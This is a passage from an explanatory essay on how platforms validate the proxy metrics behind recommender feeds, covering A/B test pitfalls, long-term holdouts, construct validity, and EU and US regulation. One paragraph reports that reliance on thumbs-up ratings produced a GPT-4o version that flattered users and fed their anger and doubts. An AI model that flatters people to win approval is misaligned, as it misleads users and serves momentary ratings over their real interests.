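where *q* is the quality of her recommendations and *e* is her staying power, which the platform can't observe. Half of new users belong to a segment that the system serves well, with a *q* of 0.75. The other half belong to a segment that it serves badly, with a *q* of 0.25. Within each segment, half have a staying power of 0.75 and half of 0.25.

A new algorithm raises quality for the badly served segment to about 0.44 and lowers it for the well-served segment to about 0.70. If 1,000 people join each month and everyone gets the new algorithm, the model gives these results.

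| | Before the change | First month | Once the user base has settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 0.625 | 0.637 | 0.611 |
| Users who leave each month | 14.1% | 13.6% | 14.6% |
| Total users | 7,111 | 7,142 | 6,862 |

Every measure improves in the first month. The user base stays above its old size for six months, drops below it in the seventh, and ends up 3.5% smaller. Badly served users come and go quickly, so the benefit of keeping more of them appears early. Well-served users stay much longer, so the losses among them take months to accumulate, but they eventually outweigh the early gain because there are three times as many well-served users.

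Checking the proxy against past experiments would not reveal this problem if the archive recorded retention at two months, because retention would still look better then. The proxy and the long-term outcome would both support a change that shrinks the service.

Ma's model shows that this can happen, but not that it often does. It happens only if the percentage gain in quality for the badly served segment is more than nine times the percentage loss for the other segment. A careful team could also spot the problem by looking at the segments separately. In the example, the share of well-served users who leave each month rises from 9.4% to 11.1% as soon as the new algorithm starts.

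### When the test groups affect each other

An ordinary A/B test assumes that what happens to people in one group doesn't affect people in the other. Chen's analysis explicitly relies on this assumption, and Amudala mentions interference between users as a statistical problem platforms face.

Suppose a booking site has 100 hotel rooms left in a city and 1,000 travellers who want one. It normally sells 50 rooms to each half of them. In a test, one half sees a new ranking that puts the last available rooms at the top. That half books 60 rooms and the other half books 40, so the new ranking appears to raise bookings by 50%. Launching it for everyone can't raise total bookings, because the site still has only 100 rooms to sell.

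Comparing the proxy with a long-term outcome wouldn't reveal the mistake, because both measures would contain the same error. Travellers who got a room may be more likely to use the site again, so the new ranking would also look better on repeat visits. Attention on a social feed is similarly scarce, and authors also adapt what they post to the ranking, which affects both groups at once.

### Are the tests good enough anyway?

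The argument so far is no reason to skip the tests, which take little effort and do reject bad proxies. For example, an accidental fault at Bing showed that the company would have been worse off judging its search results by the number of queries.

No measure is ever proved right. We can trust thermometers without proof that they measure temperature because mercury thermometers, electrical sensors and infrared cameras agree. They work in different ways, so a flaw in one is unlikely to affect the others. A proxy that a company has compared only with retention, in its own A/B tests, lacks this support, so it is reasonable to ask for more independent evidence even though proof is impossible.

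The most practical defence is that a company can adopt a proxy provisionally, monitor the results, and reverse course if something goes wrong. This works well for large problems that appear quickly in a measure other than the proxy, but badly for small harms that add up. Suppose each of 150 changes in a year lowers average well-being by 0.0005 standard deviations. By the usual rule of thumb, detecting one of these effects would take about 63 million survey answers in each group, while detecting their total, 0.075 standard deviations, would take about 2,800. But the company can measure the total only if it has kept a group of users who didn't get the changes.

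### Long-term holdouts

Such a group is called a holdout, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI) made holdouts a central part of its 2025 *Better Feeds* proposals. Platforms would start a new holdout group every year and freeze its version of the service for at least 12 months, except for changes meant to prevent direct and immediate harm. They would then compare the group with everyone else on retention, surveys about people's experiences, and broader outcomes such as well-being and conflict. The holdout would include extra people from groups at particular risk, such as minors and the heaviest users.

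KGI wants platforms to publish the overall results and let an independent auditor check them. The audit is meant to stop a company from making its new ranking look good by neglecting the old one, for instance by not retraining the old models on recent data.

This proposal is realistic, since Meta and Twitter have both published results from holdouts that ran for years, in which Meta's group saw no ads and Twitter's didn't get personalised feeds. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is "no substitute" for a well-run long-term experiment, and that even a few such experiments are very valuable for checking a surrogate.

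A holdout also has limits, however. It measures only the combined effect of a year's changes, so it can't identify which of them did the harm. It compares this year's feed with last year's, which may already have been bad for people. Users in the holdout still read posts by people who are adapting to everyone else's ranking. A year may also be too short. Facebook's published comparison for its quality scores showed a loss of activity after one month and a gain only after two years.

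### Construct validity

A holdout that measures well-being needs a good measure of well-being. Construct validity is how well a measure captures the concept it is meant to measure, and researchers assess it using several kinds of evidence. *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* (Thomas, Craswell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the main kinds for search engines. The table applies them to a survey that asks viewers whether a video was worth their time.

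| Kind of evidence | Question it answers | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | What is the target? | Decide whether "worth your time" means enjoyment now or approval the next day, and collect examples of videos that should score badly |
| Theoretical consistency | Does the score move as the concept should? | See whether it falls when viewers get the same joke five times |
| Reliability | Does repeating the measurement give a similar result? | Ask the same people about the same videos twice |
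| Concurrent validity | Does it agree with other measures of the same thing? | Compare it with viewers' diaries |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict what it should? | See whether viewers still approve of the time a month later, with their history in front of them |

Poor reliability limits what other tests can show, and people's judgements are less consistent than one might expect. Thomas and colleagues cite research in which people who judged two nearly identical documents for the same search agreed with themselves only 76% to 85% of the time. They also found that A/B test results at Bing could differ by 20% depending on whether analysts grouped the data by interaction, session or person.

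Two measures can agree because both track something other than the intended concept, so agreement alone isn't enough. For example, a measure of search relevance might agree with clicks only because both favour pages with the search terms in the title. Psychologists therefore also look for discriminant validity, which means that a measure should *not* rise with things outside the concept. A satisfaction score that rises whenever people have more free time is probably measuring free time.

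Real users' approval can be misleading too. Thomas and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which relied too heavily on thumbs-up ratings for GPT-4o and ended up with a model that flattered people and encouraged their anger and doubts. The ratings accurately recorded what users liked in the moment, but OpenAI was aiming for more than momentary approval.

Engineers learn more from deliberately making a product worse when they control how much worse it gets. A video service could add 5%, 10% and 20% more repetitive clips and see whether the score falls steadily, suddenly or not at all. Thomas and colleagues also recommend recording the conditions under which a measure has worked, such as the kinds of task and user.

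They accept that some gap between measure and target will always remain, so they propose using several measures with different flaws and looking for improvement on most of them. This helps only if the flaws differ. For example, three surveys of an app's current users would all leave out the people who quit.

### Independent experiments and a say in the target

Outside researchers can measure outcomes that a company has no reason to look at, as the Prosocial Ranking Challenge did with polarisation and trust, but they can't change a ranking for everyone. Independent surveys are easier because they require no data from the platforms. KGI notes that regulators in Britain and Australia already regularly survey people about their experiences online.

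No experiment can determine which outcome should count as success. Ekstrand and colleagues object to designers making that choice alone. They propose making users, creators and other affected people full partners in setting goals and interpreting results. This approach grew out of Scandinavian projects in which trade unions helped shape the technology their members had to use at work.

Readers, journalists and people from communities in the news could try to agree on what it means for a news feed to keep people "well informed" before anyone builds a score for it. They may not succeed, and the people with time for workshops may be unlike everyone else. Helping to choose a target also doesn't make people good at measuring it, so the group's measure would need the same validity tests as the company's.

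### What regulators require

The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closest to making large platforms produce evidence about their rankings. It imposes two main duties (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess the risks their recommender systems create, and Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. Neither article requires a platform to run a 12-month holdout or show that its proxy tracks welfare.

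The European Commission is now testing how much these duties demand. On 6 November 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok had broken both (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). The Commission is concerned that TikTok recommends more videos about subjects such as sadness or body image the more someone interacts with them. An earlier preliminary finding, in February, concerned addictive features such as infinite scroll. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok could be fined up to 6% of its parent company's worldwide turnover, and that it called the February findings "categorically false". If the Commission confirms its November findings, platforms will have a stronger reason to study the harm their objectives do, though they could still choose their own methods.

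The Act also requires platforms to explain how their recommenders work. When KGI examined these explanations in 2025, only TikTok and Snap gave any information about how they weighted signals, and no platform named the metrics it used to judge its recommender. KGI wants platforms to publish those metrics, along with the ones they use to evaluate their product teams.

Passing an outside audit has the same limits as passing a company's own tests. *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (Cen and Shah, 2020) presents a method for auditing a feed without access to its code or its users' data. An auditor could use it to test whether left-leaning and right-leaning users get similar medical advice about COVID-19, but a feed that showed everyone the same bad advice would pass.

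In 2026, U.S. state legislators introduced several bills based on proposals from the Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI). Alabama's bill would make platforms disclose their inputs and overall weights but doesn't include holdouts, according to the institute's *KGI Applauds Introduction of State Legislative Provisions*. Minnesota's bills go further and call for assessments of long-term impact, according to its *Minnesota Lawmakers Introduce State Legislation Modeled on KGI’s Better Algorithmic Feeds Guidelines*.

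The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Better Social Media Feeds Act*, includes long-term assessments and would require default feeds to maximise "one or more long-term user value metrics". This would write a proxy into law, so the bill's effect would depend heavily on which metrics count. KGI's report lists daily active use as one way platforms might measure long-term value, but it also says that claims about long-term value need evidence of what people explicitly say they want. If the law did not require such evidence, a platform might be able to comply by maximising daily active users, as many already try to do.
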